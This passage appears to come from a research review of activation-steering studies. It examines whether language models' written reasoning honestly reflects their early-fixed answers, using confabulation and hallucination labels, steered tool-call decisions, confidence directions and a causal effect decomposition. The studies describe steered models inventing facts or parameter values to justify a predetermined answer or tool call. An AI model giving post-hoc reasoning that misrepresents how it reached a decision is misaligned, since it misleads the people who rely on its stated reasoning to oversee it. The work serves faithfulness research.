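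The injection results are better evidence against breakdown than the control is. An incoherent model can easily fail to call a tool, since a nonsensical reply normally contains no call. It is much less likely to name a function from the list and fill in its parameters, which Qwen3-4B did when it set the volume to 100. If breakdown caused most of the flips, suppression should have flipped more cases than injection. Instead, injection flipped more in 11 of the 12 settings in the table. The exception is GLM-Z1-9B on When2Call at the weakest setting, where suppression flipped 10% of cases and injection flipped 3%.

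Suppression is harder to assess. The salon reply was coherent, so that flip was not a collapse, but one example cannot show how many of the other flips were like it. The flip rate for GLM-Z1-9B stayed at 10% as steering strength increased, which is hard to explain. Stronger steering should flip more cases whether it acts on the specific decision or damages the model generally. Chance variation between runs would produce a constant rate, but it should also have produced some flips in the true/false control. Perhaps about a tenth of these decisions were so close that the weakest steering could change them, while the rest did not change even at three times that strength.

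Neither study combined the two kinds of control. Cox and colleagues could have done so by using one task's answer direction on another task, for instance by adding the anachronism direction while the model judged sentences about sport. The anachronism direction would have carried real information, and they could have scaled it to exactly the sports direction's length. If it flipped as many answers as the sports direction did, steering would be changing something more general than the answer to the question, such as the model's tendency to say that something is wrong.

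## Does the written reasoning argue for the steered answer?

The text before a flipped answer could support the new answer, repeat the argument for the old one, or be nonsense. Both research groups had other language models read the replies to determine which, so their results depend partly on the questions they asked those models.

### Four kinds of flipped reply

*Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is another version of the yes-or-no study described above. In it, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini judged whether the reasoning in each flipped reply contained a false premise, and whether the final answer would follow if all the premises were true. Together, the two judgements give four categories.

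| | The answer follows | The answer does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | Sound reasoning | Non-entailment |
| At least one premise false | Confabulation | Hallucination |

(Outside this scheme, people often call any false statement by a language model a hallucination.) The "sound" category should be empty, because every flip in this experiment goes from a right answer to a wrong one, and a wrong answer cannot follow from true premises.

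In one question about three golfers, Mya finished below Ada and Mel finished above Ada, so Ada came second. When steered toward "yes", Qwen 2.5 1.5B restated that Mel finished above Ada, inferred from this that Ada finished above Mel, and agreed that Ada finished first. This is confabulation, because Ada would have won if she had beaten both of the others. The same model also confabulated in its reply about "telling on people". It equated this with whistleblowing, described it as commendable and concluded that it was appropriate. GPT-5-mini objected that the phrase usually means tattling about minor matters.

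In an example of non-entailment, Gemma 2 2B was told that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stand and asked whether it is plausible that limes are the cheapest. Steered toward "no", it repeated that limes are the cheapest, added that papayas cost more, and answered that the statement was implausible.

In the hallucination example, three birds sit on a branch. The cardinal is to the left of the wren and the wren is to the left of the quail, so the wren is second from the left. Gemma 2 2B, again steered toward "no", copied out both facts. It claimed that each described the relative positions of the cardinal and the quail, which neither does, and then rejected the correct statement without giving a reason.

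These categories are less distinct than they look in the table. In another question, a jeep is older than a wagon and a sports car is older than the jeep. Qwen 2.5 1.5B correctly worked out that the sports car is older than the wagon, then accepted the statement that the sports car is the newest. GPT-5-mini labeled this non-entailment. Yet Qwen reversed a relation here much as it did with the golfers, only in the conclusion instead of in a premise. That such similar errors can get different labels matters because Cox and colleagues draw different conclusions from the two, treating non-entailment as a sign that the answer bypassed the written reasoning.

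The scheme also has no separate category for one-sided arguments. If a model lists true facts, but only ones that make the wrong answer look attractive, the reply counts as non-entailment, just like the one about the limes. But a reader would say that only the one-sided reply argues for the steered answer.

### How common each kind is

In the pilot on Gemma 2 9B, GPT-4 classified 69 sports replies whose answers had flipped at a steering coefficient of 8 in either direction. It labelled 34 (49%) as non-entailment and 31 (45%) as confabulation, leaving four for the other two categories.

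The two main patterns occurred in the same model, on the same task and at the same steering strength. One sentence claimed that Wayne Rooney threw a touchdown in the Super Bowl. The model wrote that Rooney plays soccer and that touchdowns belong to American football, but still gave the steered answer, that the sentence was plausible. Another sentence claimed that the basketball player De'Aaron Fox scored a bicycle kick. The model wrote that bicycle kicks are common in basketball, which supports the steered answer.

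Even replies this short can be ambiguous. In one of the pilot's examples of non-entailment, the model wrote that Amari Cooper is a "football player" and that penalty kicks are part of soccer, then accepted that he had scored one. Cooper plays American football, but a reader who takes "football" to mean soccer would say that the conclusion follows from a false premise, which makes the reply confabulation.

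The 2026 study covers all five models and all four tasks. Cox and colleagues classified up to 50 flipped replies for each combination of model, task and coefficient, leaving out combinations with fewer than 20. They show the proportions as curves. Exact counts are available for a random sample of 200 replies, which GPT-5-mini classified twice to test its consistency.

| Label | First run | Second run | Same label in both runs |
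|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 108 | 122 | 98 |
| Confabulation | 47 | 41 | 34 |
| Non-entailment | 40 | 35 | 29 |
| Sound | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Hallucination makes up more than half of this sample but was rare or absent in the pilot. The steered answer followed from the stated premises in 52 replies (26%) on the first run, counting confabulation plus sound, and in 43 replies on the second. In the pilot, it followed in at least 45% of replies.

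Cox and colleagues' sampling probably explains much of the difference. The pilot used one coefficient on one of the larger models. The later sample covers the whole range of coefficients, and every setting with at least 50 flips contributes 50 replies, however badly the steering has damaged the text. The sample also leaves out settings with fewer than 20 flips, which tends to exclude weak steering, where few answers change but the text is probably least damaged. GPT-5-mini may also find false premises more readily than GPT-4 did. The 54% figure for hallucination is therefore an average over a fairly arbitrary set of coefficients, and a different set would have given a different figure.

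### Stronger steering and harder tasks

Cox and colleagues found that the share of hallucinations generally rises with steering strength, which fits the increase in unreadable replies at high coefficients. Their six printed examples are too few to establish a trend, but they follow the same order, with confabulation at an absolute coefficient of 2, non-entailment at 6 and 12, and hallucination at 12 and 14.

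The replies to weak steering are therefore the most useful for judging whether the text argues for the new answer. Cox and colleagues point out that a confabulating model has to choose a falsehood that makes its later conclusion look supported, which suggests that it can still reason. This is a good argument against general breakdown in the confabulated replies, but it doesn't apply to the hallucinations, which become more common as the steering gets stronger.

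Hallucination is also consistently more common on Logical Deduction than on the other tasks. One likely reason is that the prompt already contains every relevant fact. On a sports question, a single invented fact, such as that Messi plays basketball, can make the wrong answer follow. On a logic question, a false premise must contradict the prompt, and the wrong answer follows only if that premise also fits with the other stated relations. Another possible reason is that the answer direction predicts the answer least well on this task. If the direction captures less of what determines the answer, more of the flips may come from steering damaging the model's output, which would also make a coherent argument less likely.

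### How reliable are the four labels?

GPT-5-mini gave the same label twice in 163 of the 200 cases, or 81.5%. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because a judge that calls more than half of all replies hallucinations will often repeat itself. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement we would expect if the two runs were unrelated but used each label as often as they did. The counts in the table give p_e = (108 × 122 + 47 × 41 + 40 × 35 + 5 × 2) / 200², or 0.41, so kappa is about 0.68. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

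Of the 37 labels that changed between the judge's two runs, 34 changed to or from hallucination, and none changed between confabulation and non-entailment. So the judge, GPT-5-mini, separates invented support from ignored evidence quite consistently, but is less consistent about whether a reply is too confused to be either. Cox and colleagues report 82.9% consistency for the confabulation label, which is the share of second-run confabulations that had the same label in the first run. Of the 47 first-run confabulations, only 34 (72%) kept their label in the second run.

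A judge can make the same mistake twice, so consistent labels may still be wrong. Comparing its labels with those of human readers would be a better check. Jo (2026) did this in *Committed Before Reasoning*, a study of one question that Qwen3-8B nearly always gets wrong: whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Before scoring, Jo decided to accept a model as judge only if it agreed with human labels at least 95% of the time. In 62 of 64 cases, the judge and the human labels agreed on which answer the model had committed to. They agreed only 82.8% of the time on whether the answer came before the reasoning, so Jo dropped that label from all claims.

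GPT-5-mini could not have met that standard on the four-way scheme. It gave 37 replies different labels on its two runs, and at most one of the two labels can match a human reader's. Even if one label matched for each of those replies and both matched for the other 163, its average agreement would be about 91%. However, Jo's label is much easier to apply, because it only requires finding the model's recommendation.

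Another problem is that Cox and colleagues gave the judge, GPT-5-mini, the correct answer along with the model's answer, which was always wrong. This helps the judge catch errors, but it also reveals that there must be an error somewhere, so the judge may keep looking until it finds one. The risk is greatest on Social Chemistry, where many premises are value judgements. If GPT-5-mini had judged telling on people appropriate, it might well have accepted the comparison with whistleblowing.

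Mixing in wrong answers that the models gave without steering would help, and there are plenty of them. If false premises supported these mistakes just as often, confabulation would be a normal feature of wrong answers from small models, and we would learn little about steering from finding it in steered replies.

### Six ways to change a decision about a tool

For the decisions about tool calls, Esakkiraja and colleagues compared each steered reply with the same model's unsteered reply to the same prompt. They used the strongest steering in each setting. Two judge models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, assigned one of six labels to describe how the steered reply differed.

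| Label | How the steered reply differs from the unsteered one |
|---|---|
| Confabulated support | It invents facts, parameter values or wishes of the user |
| Constraint override | It notices an obstacle, such as an unsuitable tool, and dismisses it on weak grounds |
| Seamless divergence | It argues fluently for a different action, with no sign of conflict |
| Inflated deliberation | It hedges and re-evaluates much more |
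| Decision instability | It starts arguing for one action and then turns to another |
| No meaningful difference | It differs only in wording |

The next table covers cases in which steering changed the decision, either toward calling a tool (injection) or away from it (suppression). The count for each label includes only cases in which both judges chose that label, and the counts include no cases that either judge labeled "no meaningful difference."

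| Steering, model and benchmark | Flips | Judges agree | Confabulated support | Constraint override | Seamless divergence | Inflated deliberation | Decision instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection, Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 62 | 58 | 53 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Injection, GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 21 | 18 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Injection, Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 53 | 38 | 21 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
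| Injection, GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 79 | 47 | 23 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Suppression, Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 45 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 18 | 2 |
| Suppression, GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Suppression, Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Suppression, GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | 39 | 2 | 0 | 11 | 2 | 24 |

Injection and suppression produce very different text. In 156 of the 161 agreed injection flips, the model either invented support for the call or dismissed an obstacle. Only 4 of the 88 agreed suppression flips involved invented support. On When2Call, suppression mostly made the models hesitate for longer (25 of 36 flips). On BFCL, they more often argued for one action and then switched to another (30 of 52).

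The request to play "Baby Shark" is an example of constraint override. Under injection, Qwen3-4B still wrote that its only tool adjusts the volume and that the request was "about playing music, not adjusting volume". It then suggested that the user might want the song played through the volume function, and concluded from this that the correct action was to set the volume to 100.

In the Pleasanton salon example, suppression led to inflated deliberation. Without steering, the model took five sentences to match the request to the search function and call it. With steering, it pointed out that the function's description gave "New York, NY" as a sample location, and wrote that "Pleasanton" without a state might not be acceptable. It produced 2.87 times as much reasoning as it did without steering, then decided against the call. The description did contain that sample location, but the model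 gave this trivial detail far too much weight.

Flips towards calling a tool may also require more invention than flips away from it. If the user has not supplied a value that a function requires, the model can hardly make the call without making one up, and the judges were told to count invented parameter values as confabulated support. Some of the 53 confabulations in the first row may therefore follow almost automatically from the decision to call a tool. To decline a call, the model only has to raise a doubt, and most prompts contain something it can question. Wrong tool calls by unsteered models would be a useful comparison here too, because they may contain just as many inventions.

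### When the text changes but the decision does not

Steering can also affect the reasoning without changing the action. When asked for the weather in Quintana Roo, a Mexican state, Qwen3-4B made the same call to the weather function with and without suppression, but its reasoning was 3.57 times as long with suppression. The longer reasoning listed cities the user might have meant and discussed whether the function accepted states and whether to ask the user which city they wanted.

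In an injection example, the user asked for an application's name and version, which none of the tools could provide. The steered model first wrote that it needed a weather function, which was unrelated to the request. It then went through the available tools, found none suitable and declined, as it had without steering.

When suppression failed to change the decision and the judges agreed, they found inflated deliberation in 76 of 199 cases and no meaningful difference in 119. For injection, they found inflated deliberation in 28 of 154 such cases and no meaningful difference in 120. So failed steering often leaves the text largely unchanged, and when the text does change, it usually shows extra hesitation.

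Esakkiraja and colleagues also counted the reasoning tokens. The table shows the average number before and after steering, with their reported average ratio in brackets.

| Steering, model and benchmark | Decision flipped | Decision unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Injection, Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 420 → 735 (1.75) | 158 → 156 (0.98) |
| Injection, GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 542 → 568 (1.05) | 261 → 365 (1.40) |
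| Injection, Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 431 → 598 (1.39) | 307 → 305 (1.00) |
| Injection, GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 716 → 959 (1.34) | 709 → 819 (1.16) |
| Suppression, Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 537 → 741 (1.38) | 208 → 477 (2.30) |
| Suppression, GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 1,062 → 1,606 (1.51) | 678 → 645 (0.95) |
| Suppression, Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 442 → 791 (1.79) | 266 → 474 (1.78) |
| Suppression, GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 623 → 1,262 (2.02) | 259 → 565 (2.18) |

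For Qwen3-4B under injection, the reasoning grew only when the decision flipped, as if the extra text justified the new action. Esakkiraja and colleagues likewise interpret the general increase as a sign that the models tend to conform to the direction of the push. The suppression results don't support that interpretation very well, because in three of the four suppression settings the reasoning also grew by about 80% or more when the model kept its original decision. Steering may lengthen the reasoning simply by disturbing the model. The reasoning lengths under the true/false control direction, which never changed a decision, would help test this.

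In all eight rows, the unsteered reasoning was longer in the cases that later flipped than in the unchanged ones, and in four rows it was at least twice as long. The models had probably found these decisions harder. The difference in length makes the ratios hard to compare, because the same number of extra tokens is a larger proportional increase in a short text. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, suppression added an average of 204 tokens to the flipped cases and 269 to the unchanged ones, a much smaller difference than the ratios of 1.38 and 2.30 suggest.

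### Agreement between two judges

The two judges agreed in 62% to 93% of cases, depending on the setting. If they chose at random from six equally likely labels, they would agree 1 time in 6. Esakkiraja and colleagues incorrectly give this chance level as 1 in 36, which is the probability that both judges choose one particular label.

Chance agreement is higher than 1 in 6 when some labels are much more common than others. For Qwen3-4B under injection on When2Call, the judges labelled 53 of the 93 agreed cases "confabulated support" and 33 "no meaningful difference". Two judges choosing at random with those frequencies would agree about 45% of the time, far below the actual 93%. In the weakest setting, GLM-Z1-9B under injection on BFCL, a similar calculation gives about 30%, compared with an actual 62%. Agreement is therefore above chance in both settings, but by less than a comparison with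 1 in 36 suggests.

Counting only the flips on which the judges agreed leaves out a quarter of the injection flips and more than a third of the suppression flips. This hardly affects the conclusion for injection. On BFCL, the judges most often disagreed about whether the model had invented support or overridden a constraint, and either way it was arguing for the call. On When2Call, Qwen3-4B invented support in 53 of 62 flips (85%), even if we count none of the disputed flips as invented support.

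The suppression figures are less reliable. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the judges agreed on only 27 of the 45 flips. Across all cases in that setting, they most often disagreed over whether the text showed inflated deliberation or seamless divergence, which is roughly the question of whether it merely hesitates or argues for declining the call.

Both judges knew which reply was steered and in which direction, so they may have expected to find distortions. They were instructed to prefer "no meaningful difference" when the evidence was weak, and they chose it in about two thirds of the cases where they agreed and the decision held. This suggests they were not finding distortions everywhere, though a test with the labels hidden would be more convincing.

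The third study of steering, *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks*, also reports confabulated reasoning for the steered option. Because there are several options, the text has to support one particular alternative rather than just cast doubt on the original answer.

Steered models often argue for the steered answer, but far from always. They nearly always did so when injection made them call a tool. When steering flipped the answer to a yes-or-no question, the stated premises supported the new answer in roughly a fifth to a half of the replies that the judges classified.

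## When does steering fail, and are reasoning models harder to steer?

Cox and colleagues also tried steering one reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, but this flipped few answers on any task, and the answer direction did hardly better than the control directions. This was true even on Anachronisms, where a probe predicted the model's answer with an AUC above 0.9 before any reasoning. On the other three tasks, the probes did considerably worse than they had on the instruction-tuned models.

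Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B are reasoning models too, yet Esakkiraja and colleagues changed up to 79% of their decisions about tools by steering them. Qwen3-4B was even easier to steer when its written reasoning was switched on. At the strongest setting on When2Call, steering changed 62% of its decisions with reasoning and 29% without it, the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning protected decisions from steering. Perhaps this is because steering acts on the hundreds of extra tokens the model writes while reasoning, and the model then reads that steered text before deciding.

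### Why GPT-OSS 20B might be different

Cox and colleagues speculate that training is responsible. Reinforcement learning rewards a reasoning model for text that leads to right answers, so the model may work out its answer mostly in the text and depend less on any early signal. This explanation fits the weak probe results well and agrees with Fu and colleagues' finding that reasoning models tend to rely more on their written steps.

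This explanation accounts less well for the failed steering. Cox and colleagues steer while the model writes, so if the answer depends on the text, steering that changed the text should have changed the answer too. Either the steering didn't change the reasoning, or the model went wrong and then corrected itself. Reading the steered replies would show which, but for this model they report only probe scores and flip rates.

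A model that holds firmly to its early answer could resist steering just as much as one that ignores it. Cox and colleagues steered only the reply, so a model committed to its early answer could keep returning to the original signal in the prompt. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the prompt as well as the reply, which may be part of the reason they succeeded.

GPT-OSS 20B also has a different architecture, a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks and selects a few of them for each token. Adding a vector can therefore change which networks run as well as their input. Esakkiraja and colleagues left the model out of their steering experiments because they thought it needed a different technique. They may be right, though accidentally changing which networks run would more likely scramble the answers than leave them unchanged.

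The steering may have been too weak. However, Cox and colleagues omit the control results at coefficients where fewer than half of the replies had a readable answer, which suggests that some of the steering was strong enough to ruin the text. Perhaps every strength either had no effect or broke the model. They also steered at the layer where the probe was most accurate, but steering may have more effect at a different layer.

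Model size may also matter. Among the instruction-tuned models, the answer direction beat the controls by the widest margin in the two largest, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Cox and colleagues attribute this to weaker control effects in those models rather than better answer directions. GPT-OSS 20B continues that trend in its low control flip rates, but departs from it because its flip rates for the answer direction are also low.

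Finally, a decision to call a tool may be easier to steer than a factual answer. A user who asks for "Baby Shark" might conceivably want the volume turned up, but a sentence that puts an iPhone at Iwo Jima is anachronistic on any reading. A model that reasons at length has many chances to restate such a fact. Some of the tool decisions were also wrong before steering, which may have made them easier to change.

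Only one model resisted steering, and it differs from the other two in all these ways, so we can't identify the cause from this evidence. It would take little compute to start by running the anachronism questions on Qwen3-4B with its reasoning on and off. If steering flipped those answers, the cause would have to be something particular to GPT-OSS 20B or to how the researchers steered it.

### Which questions resist

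The task matters for instruction-tuned models too. Cox and colleagues' probes were weak on Logical Deduction, which they interpret as a sign that models work out those answers while writing. That would fit the lower rate of post-hoc reasoning on step-by-step mathematics in *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks*.

Another experiment by Cox and colleagues complicates this interpretation. For each model and task, they took 50 replies with correct answers and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, so the model had to answer immediately. In a second version, they had OpenAI's GPT-5 make small edits to the reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives the share of answers that changed, averaged across the five models, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

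| Task | Reasoning removed | Reasoning edited to imply the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 7% (2–14%) | 68% (52–78%) |
| Social Chemistry | 1% (0–2%) | 18% (10–38%) |
| Sports Understanding | 24% (10–52%) | 36% (16–54%) |
| Logical Deduction | 6% (0–20%) | 32% (18–40%) |

Removing the written reasoning changed 6% of the models' logic answers, compared with 24% of their answers on Sports Understanding, where the probes were much better. Qwen 2.5 3B kept all 50 of its logic answers, although its probe had an AUC of only 0.69. These results are evidence against the idea that the models worked out their logic answers in the text, because removing it should then have changed those answers most.

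So this model could reach those answers without writing any reasoning. It may have computed them from the question just before answering, or it may already have represented them at the colon in a form that a single direction doesn't capture. The reasoning in the prompt's worked examples probably helped, because when Cox and colleagues removed that reasoning as well, the same model's accuracy was about 11 points lower than with reasoning.

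A poor probe is therefore weak evidence that an answer depends on the written steps, but it does matter for steering. On Logical Deduction, researchers are steering along a poor estimate of whatever determines the answer, so a failure to flip the answer would tell us little about how firmly it is fixed.

### Steering the decision to stop

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, steered three larger reasoning models partway through their reasoning: Olmo 3 32B Think, Qwen 3 32B and a 32B Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1 (Distill 32B below). They intervened just after an answer proposal, which is a sentence where the model reaches an answer and could plausibly stop.

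The models usually keep reasoning after they propose an answer. On five sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, about 87% of the reasoning traces contained only one distinct answer, yet the models proposed an answer about eight times per trace on average. The next word was "Wait", "But" or something similar after more than half of the proposals that came before the last one.

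To find a direction for confidence, Cheng and colleagues interrupted the model at each proposal with the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". They computed the expected rating from the probabilities of the ten digits:

c = 0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + … + 9 × p(9)

The confidence direction is the average activation for 100 proposals with high ratings minus the average for 100 with low ratings. A commitment direction, used for comparison, is the average activation at final proposals minus the average at earlier ones.

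They then pushed the model at a single token, the last one of the proposal, and measured the probability that the next word would begin a reconsideration. The vector they added had the same length as the average activation at that point in the model. The last two columns show the difference in stated confidence between the two opposite pushes, on the 0-to-9 scale.

| Model | Reconsidering: less / more confidence | Reconsidering: less / more commitment | Stated confidence: confidence direction | Stated confidence: commitment direction |
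|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | +0.36 / −0.22 | +0.26 / −0.30 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | +0.42 / −0.22 | +0.40 / −0.24 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| Distill 32B | +0.40 / −0.34 | +0.43 / −0.38 | 6.1 | 0.6 |

The confidence direction controls reconsidering about as well as the commitment direction, which Cheng and colleagues built for that purpose, but the commitment direction has little effect on stated confidence. These figures are slightly inflated because they show the best of five directions for each model. The two directions are nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028 around the layers where the confidence direction works best. When Cheng and colleagues translated the directions into vocabulary, the confidence direction in Olmo corresponded to words like "flawless" and "questionable", while the negative end of the commitment direction corresponded mostly to connectives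 like "However" and "But".

Two controls rule out simpler explanations of what the confidence direction encodes. The first tested whether it encodes only the probability that the next word is "Wait". Cheng and colleagues built a direction from that probability, and it controlled reconsidering better than the confidence direction did but moved stated confidence by only 0.4 to 1.1 points. The second tested whether the confidence direction encodes how far the reasoning has progressed, since confidence tends to rise as the reasoning proceeds. When they balanced the high- and low-confidence groups by position, which removed 83% of the difference in position, the new direction kept 89% of the effect. General damage to the model is not a good explanation either, because pushing in opposite directions had opposite effects.

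The effect also appears in longer text. Steering towards confidence at every token after a mid-trace proposal shortened the rest of the reply by 1,323 tokens on average and reduced the number of further proposals by about four. Steering away from confidence added 2,511 tokens and nearly five proposals. Accuracy changed little in both cases.

The models stayed coherent when a single token was steered with a push as long as the activation itself, but when Cheng and colleagues steered from the start of the reasoning, they used a tenth of that length to avoid incoherent replies. A small error repeated over thousands of tokens can evidently do a lot of harm. This may be relevant to GPT-OSS 20B, where Cox and colleagues also steered every token.

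Changing the text can be as effective as changing the activations. When Cheng and colleagues added a confident sentence restating the answer, all three models stopped soon afterwards more often than they did under the strongest single-token steering. Repetition explains part of this effect, because a neutral restatement also made the models stop earlier. Adding a doubtful sentence to a final proposal did not reliably restart the reasoning, and the strongest steering worked better.

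Reasoning models can therefore be steered. But Cheng and colleagues changed whether the model continued or stopped, and did not try to change its answer. Stopping is a kind of action, like calling a tool, so their results are consistent with the idea that actions are easier to steer than factual answers, but they did not test that idea.

### Directions that predict correctness but do not produce it

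Attempts to steer models towards right answers failed in two other studies. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model (3 million parameters) on an arithmetic puzzle. The model receives six numbers and must combine some of them to reach a target, writing out every step and marking each return to an earlier state. Its final expression was correct on 71% of test problems.

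Probes predicted this success better than chance from early in the reasoning, and reached an AUC of about 0.94 by the end. Nwadike and colleagues then steered with three kinds of direction: probe weights, differences of means, and vectors optimised directly to make correct final answers more likely. They tested 236 selected conditions, varying the layer, component, text position and steering strength, and ran each on 256 or 512 test problems.

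None of this helped consistently. Among the attention-head results, the difference of means corrected 5 of 256 answers and spoiled 4, the optimised vector corrected 5 and spoiled 3, and probe weights across all 22 attention heads corrected 3 and spoiled 7. At 71% accuracy, there would have been about 74 wrong answers to correct. More frequent steering changed more answers, mostly for the worse. Steering did alter the length of the reasoning and how often the model backtracked.

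Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports a similar failure in Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. On a synthetic logic task, a probe read the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, and predicted with an AUC of 0.758 whether the eventual answer would be correct. The model's confidence in its own tokens predicted this with an AUC of 0.515. However, steering along directions derived from probes did not improve the answers.

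These directions came from probes in earlier work on the same model, so the result does not show that the 0.758 probe steers badly. Kirin also limits the negative finding to the methods, strengths and sample sizes in the study. Still, there is good reason to expect little from such steering, because a probe may partly detect that a question is hard, and changing that signal would not make the question easier. On a second set of questions, token confidence plus simple features of the question, such as the number of steps in the proof, predicted success about as well as the activations did (0.681 against 0.683).

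The probe picked out the correct answer in 74% of 73 pairs of answers to the same question, so it was not only detecting the question's difficulty. But a fine-tuned language model given only the visible text did about as well, so much of the signal may reflect reasoning that is going badly.

A probe can also be a poor steering direction for a purely statistical reason. Suppose one entry of an activation contains the answer plus some noise, and another contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first, giving the weights (1, −1), although the second entry has nothing to do with the answer. Half of a push along those weights therefore changes the noise entry. The difference of means would avoid this because it would be close to (1, 0). This problem cannot explain the steering failures Nwadike and colleagues found, because their differences of means and optimised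 vectors failed as well.

A fixed vector has a more basic limit on their task, because the solution differs from problem to problem. Six numbers can be ordered, grouped and combined in about 31 million ways, counting duplicates and illegal steps. The vector is the same for every problem, so it cannot contain the solution to each one. At best it could make the model search more carefully. A single direction can produce "yes", "call a tool" or "stop here", probably because each of these changes means much the same thing in every example.

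By that reasoning, steering should have worked on GPT-OSS 20B's anachronism answers, because "anachronistic" also means the same thing in every question and the probe could decode it. The correctness studies therefore don't explain why it failed.

### Does limited computation favour an early answer?

Cox and colleagues think post-hoc reasoning matters for reasoning models even though they could not steer one. They argue that if a model is already confident before it reasons, and computation is limited, deriving the answer again uses computation that adds little. They therefore expect training to encourage the model to write less when it is confident, and to discount reasoning that contradicts a confident early answer. If the model makes a mistake partway through its reasoning, it may do better to return to its first answer than to follow the mistake to its conclusion. When the first answer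 is wrong, the same habit would produce confabulation or non-entailment.

The second half of the argument can be made exact for a yes-or-no question. Let p be the chance that the early answer is right and q the chance that the written reasoning leads to the right one, and assume that their errors are independent. When the two disagree, exactly one is right. The early answer is the better choice if

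p(1 − q) > q(1 − p), which simplifies to p > q.

With p = 0.95 and q = 0.80, the early answer is right in about 83% of disagreements. If the two values are swapped, the reasoning is right just as often, so the model should trust it instead.

The edited reasoning in the table above gives a rough test of this rule, and the results do not fit it. Average accuracy on Anachronisms is about the same with and without reasoning, so relying on the text does little to improve accuracy, yet the models followed the misleading text in 68% of cases. On Logical Deduction, where reasoning raises accuracy by nearly 10 points, they followed it in 32%. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models form an early answer but that contrary reasoning can often override it. This is a much weaker claim than that the models defend their early answer.

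A weakness of the comparison is that the edits may have been easier to spot on the logic questions, where they contradict the prompt. The models might therefore have been judging the quality of the text rather than weighing it against an early belief. All five models are also instruction-tuned, while the argument is about reasoning models.

Cheng and colleagues provide better evidence that confident models write less. When they raised the models' confidence partway through the reasoning, the models stopped sooner and lost little accuracy. Confidence therefore does affect the length of the reasoning, and much of the extra checking did little to improve accuracy. Esakkiraja and colleagues' results on tool decisions are consistent with this, since the unsteered reasoning was shorter in the cases where steering later failed to change the decision.

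But without intervention, the models Cheng and colleagues studied did not save tokens this way. They repeatedly proposed the same answer, and within a trace, stated confidence correlated only weakly with stopping (0.22, where the measure allowed a maximum of 0.57). The argument holds only if training penalizes extra tokens, and a reward that depends only on the final answer does not penalize repeated checking.

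Extra checking also helps more on hard problems. Steering Olmo towards confidence from the first token lowered its accuracy on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, from 80.8% to 75.8%. The drop is only about 6 answers out of 120, but accuracy recovered to 79.2% when Cheng and colleagues waited 5,000 tokens before steering.

They also noticed unsteered traces in which the model wrote about how much time it had spent, then settled for an answer without expressing confidence in it. A limit on computation may well have ended the reasoning in those cases, but the model was not defending a confident early answer.

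## Does the steered answer act through the written reasoning or around it?

When steering flips a model's answer and the written reasoning supports the new answer, the steering may have changed the answer through that reasoning or bypassed it. To find out which, researchers have to vary whether steering is on independently of which text is in the model's context when it answers.

Let s be 1 if steering is on while the model processes the reasoning and answers, and 0 if it is off. C(s′) is the reasoning the model wrote with steering on (s′ = 1) or off (s′ = 0). Y(s, C(s′)) is 1 if the model, given that reasoning and steering setting s, gives the answer that steering favours, and 0 otherwise. An ordinary steering experiment measures only Y(0, C(0)), with steering off throughout, and Y(1, C(1)), with steering on throughout. To measure Y(1, C(0)) and Y(0, C(1)), researchers have to copy the reasoning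 from one run into another.

Averages over many questions give three effects:

total effect = Y(1, C(1)) − Y(0, C(0))

direct effect = Y(1, C(0)) − Y(0, C(0))

text-carried effect = Y(0, C(1)) − Y(0, C(0))

The direct effect is how often steering flips the answer when the model keeps its original reasoning. The text-carried effect is how often an unsteered model flips its answer when given the reasoning written under steering.

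Some invented numbers show how these can combine. Suppose a model gives the steered answer to none of 100 questions without steering, and full steering flips its answer on 60 of them. The table gives the number of flips in three imaginary models.

| Imaginary model (invented numbers) | Direct effect | Text-carried effect | Sum | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes work separately | 20 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
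| Many flips need both routes | 10 | 15 | 25 | 60 |
| Either route is often enough | 50 | 45 | 95 | 60 |

The effects add up only in the top row. Suppose a model gives the steered answer once the influences in its favour reach 5 points, and the push and the altered text contribute 3 points each. Neither flips the answer alone, but together they do. If 2 points were enough, either would flip it alone, and adding the two effects would count the same flip twice. So subtracting one effect from the total may not give the other. In the middle row, subtracting the direct effect from the total would attribute 50 flips to the text, when the text alone produces 15.

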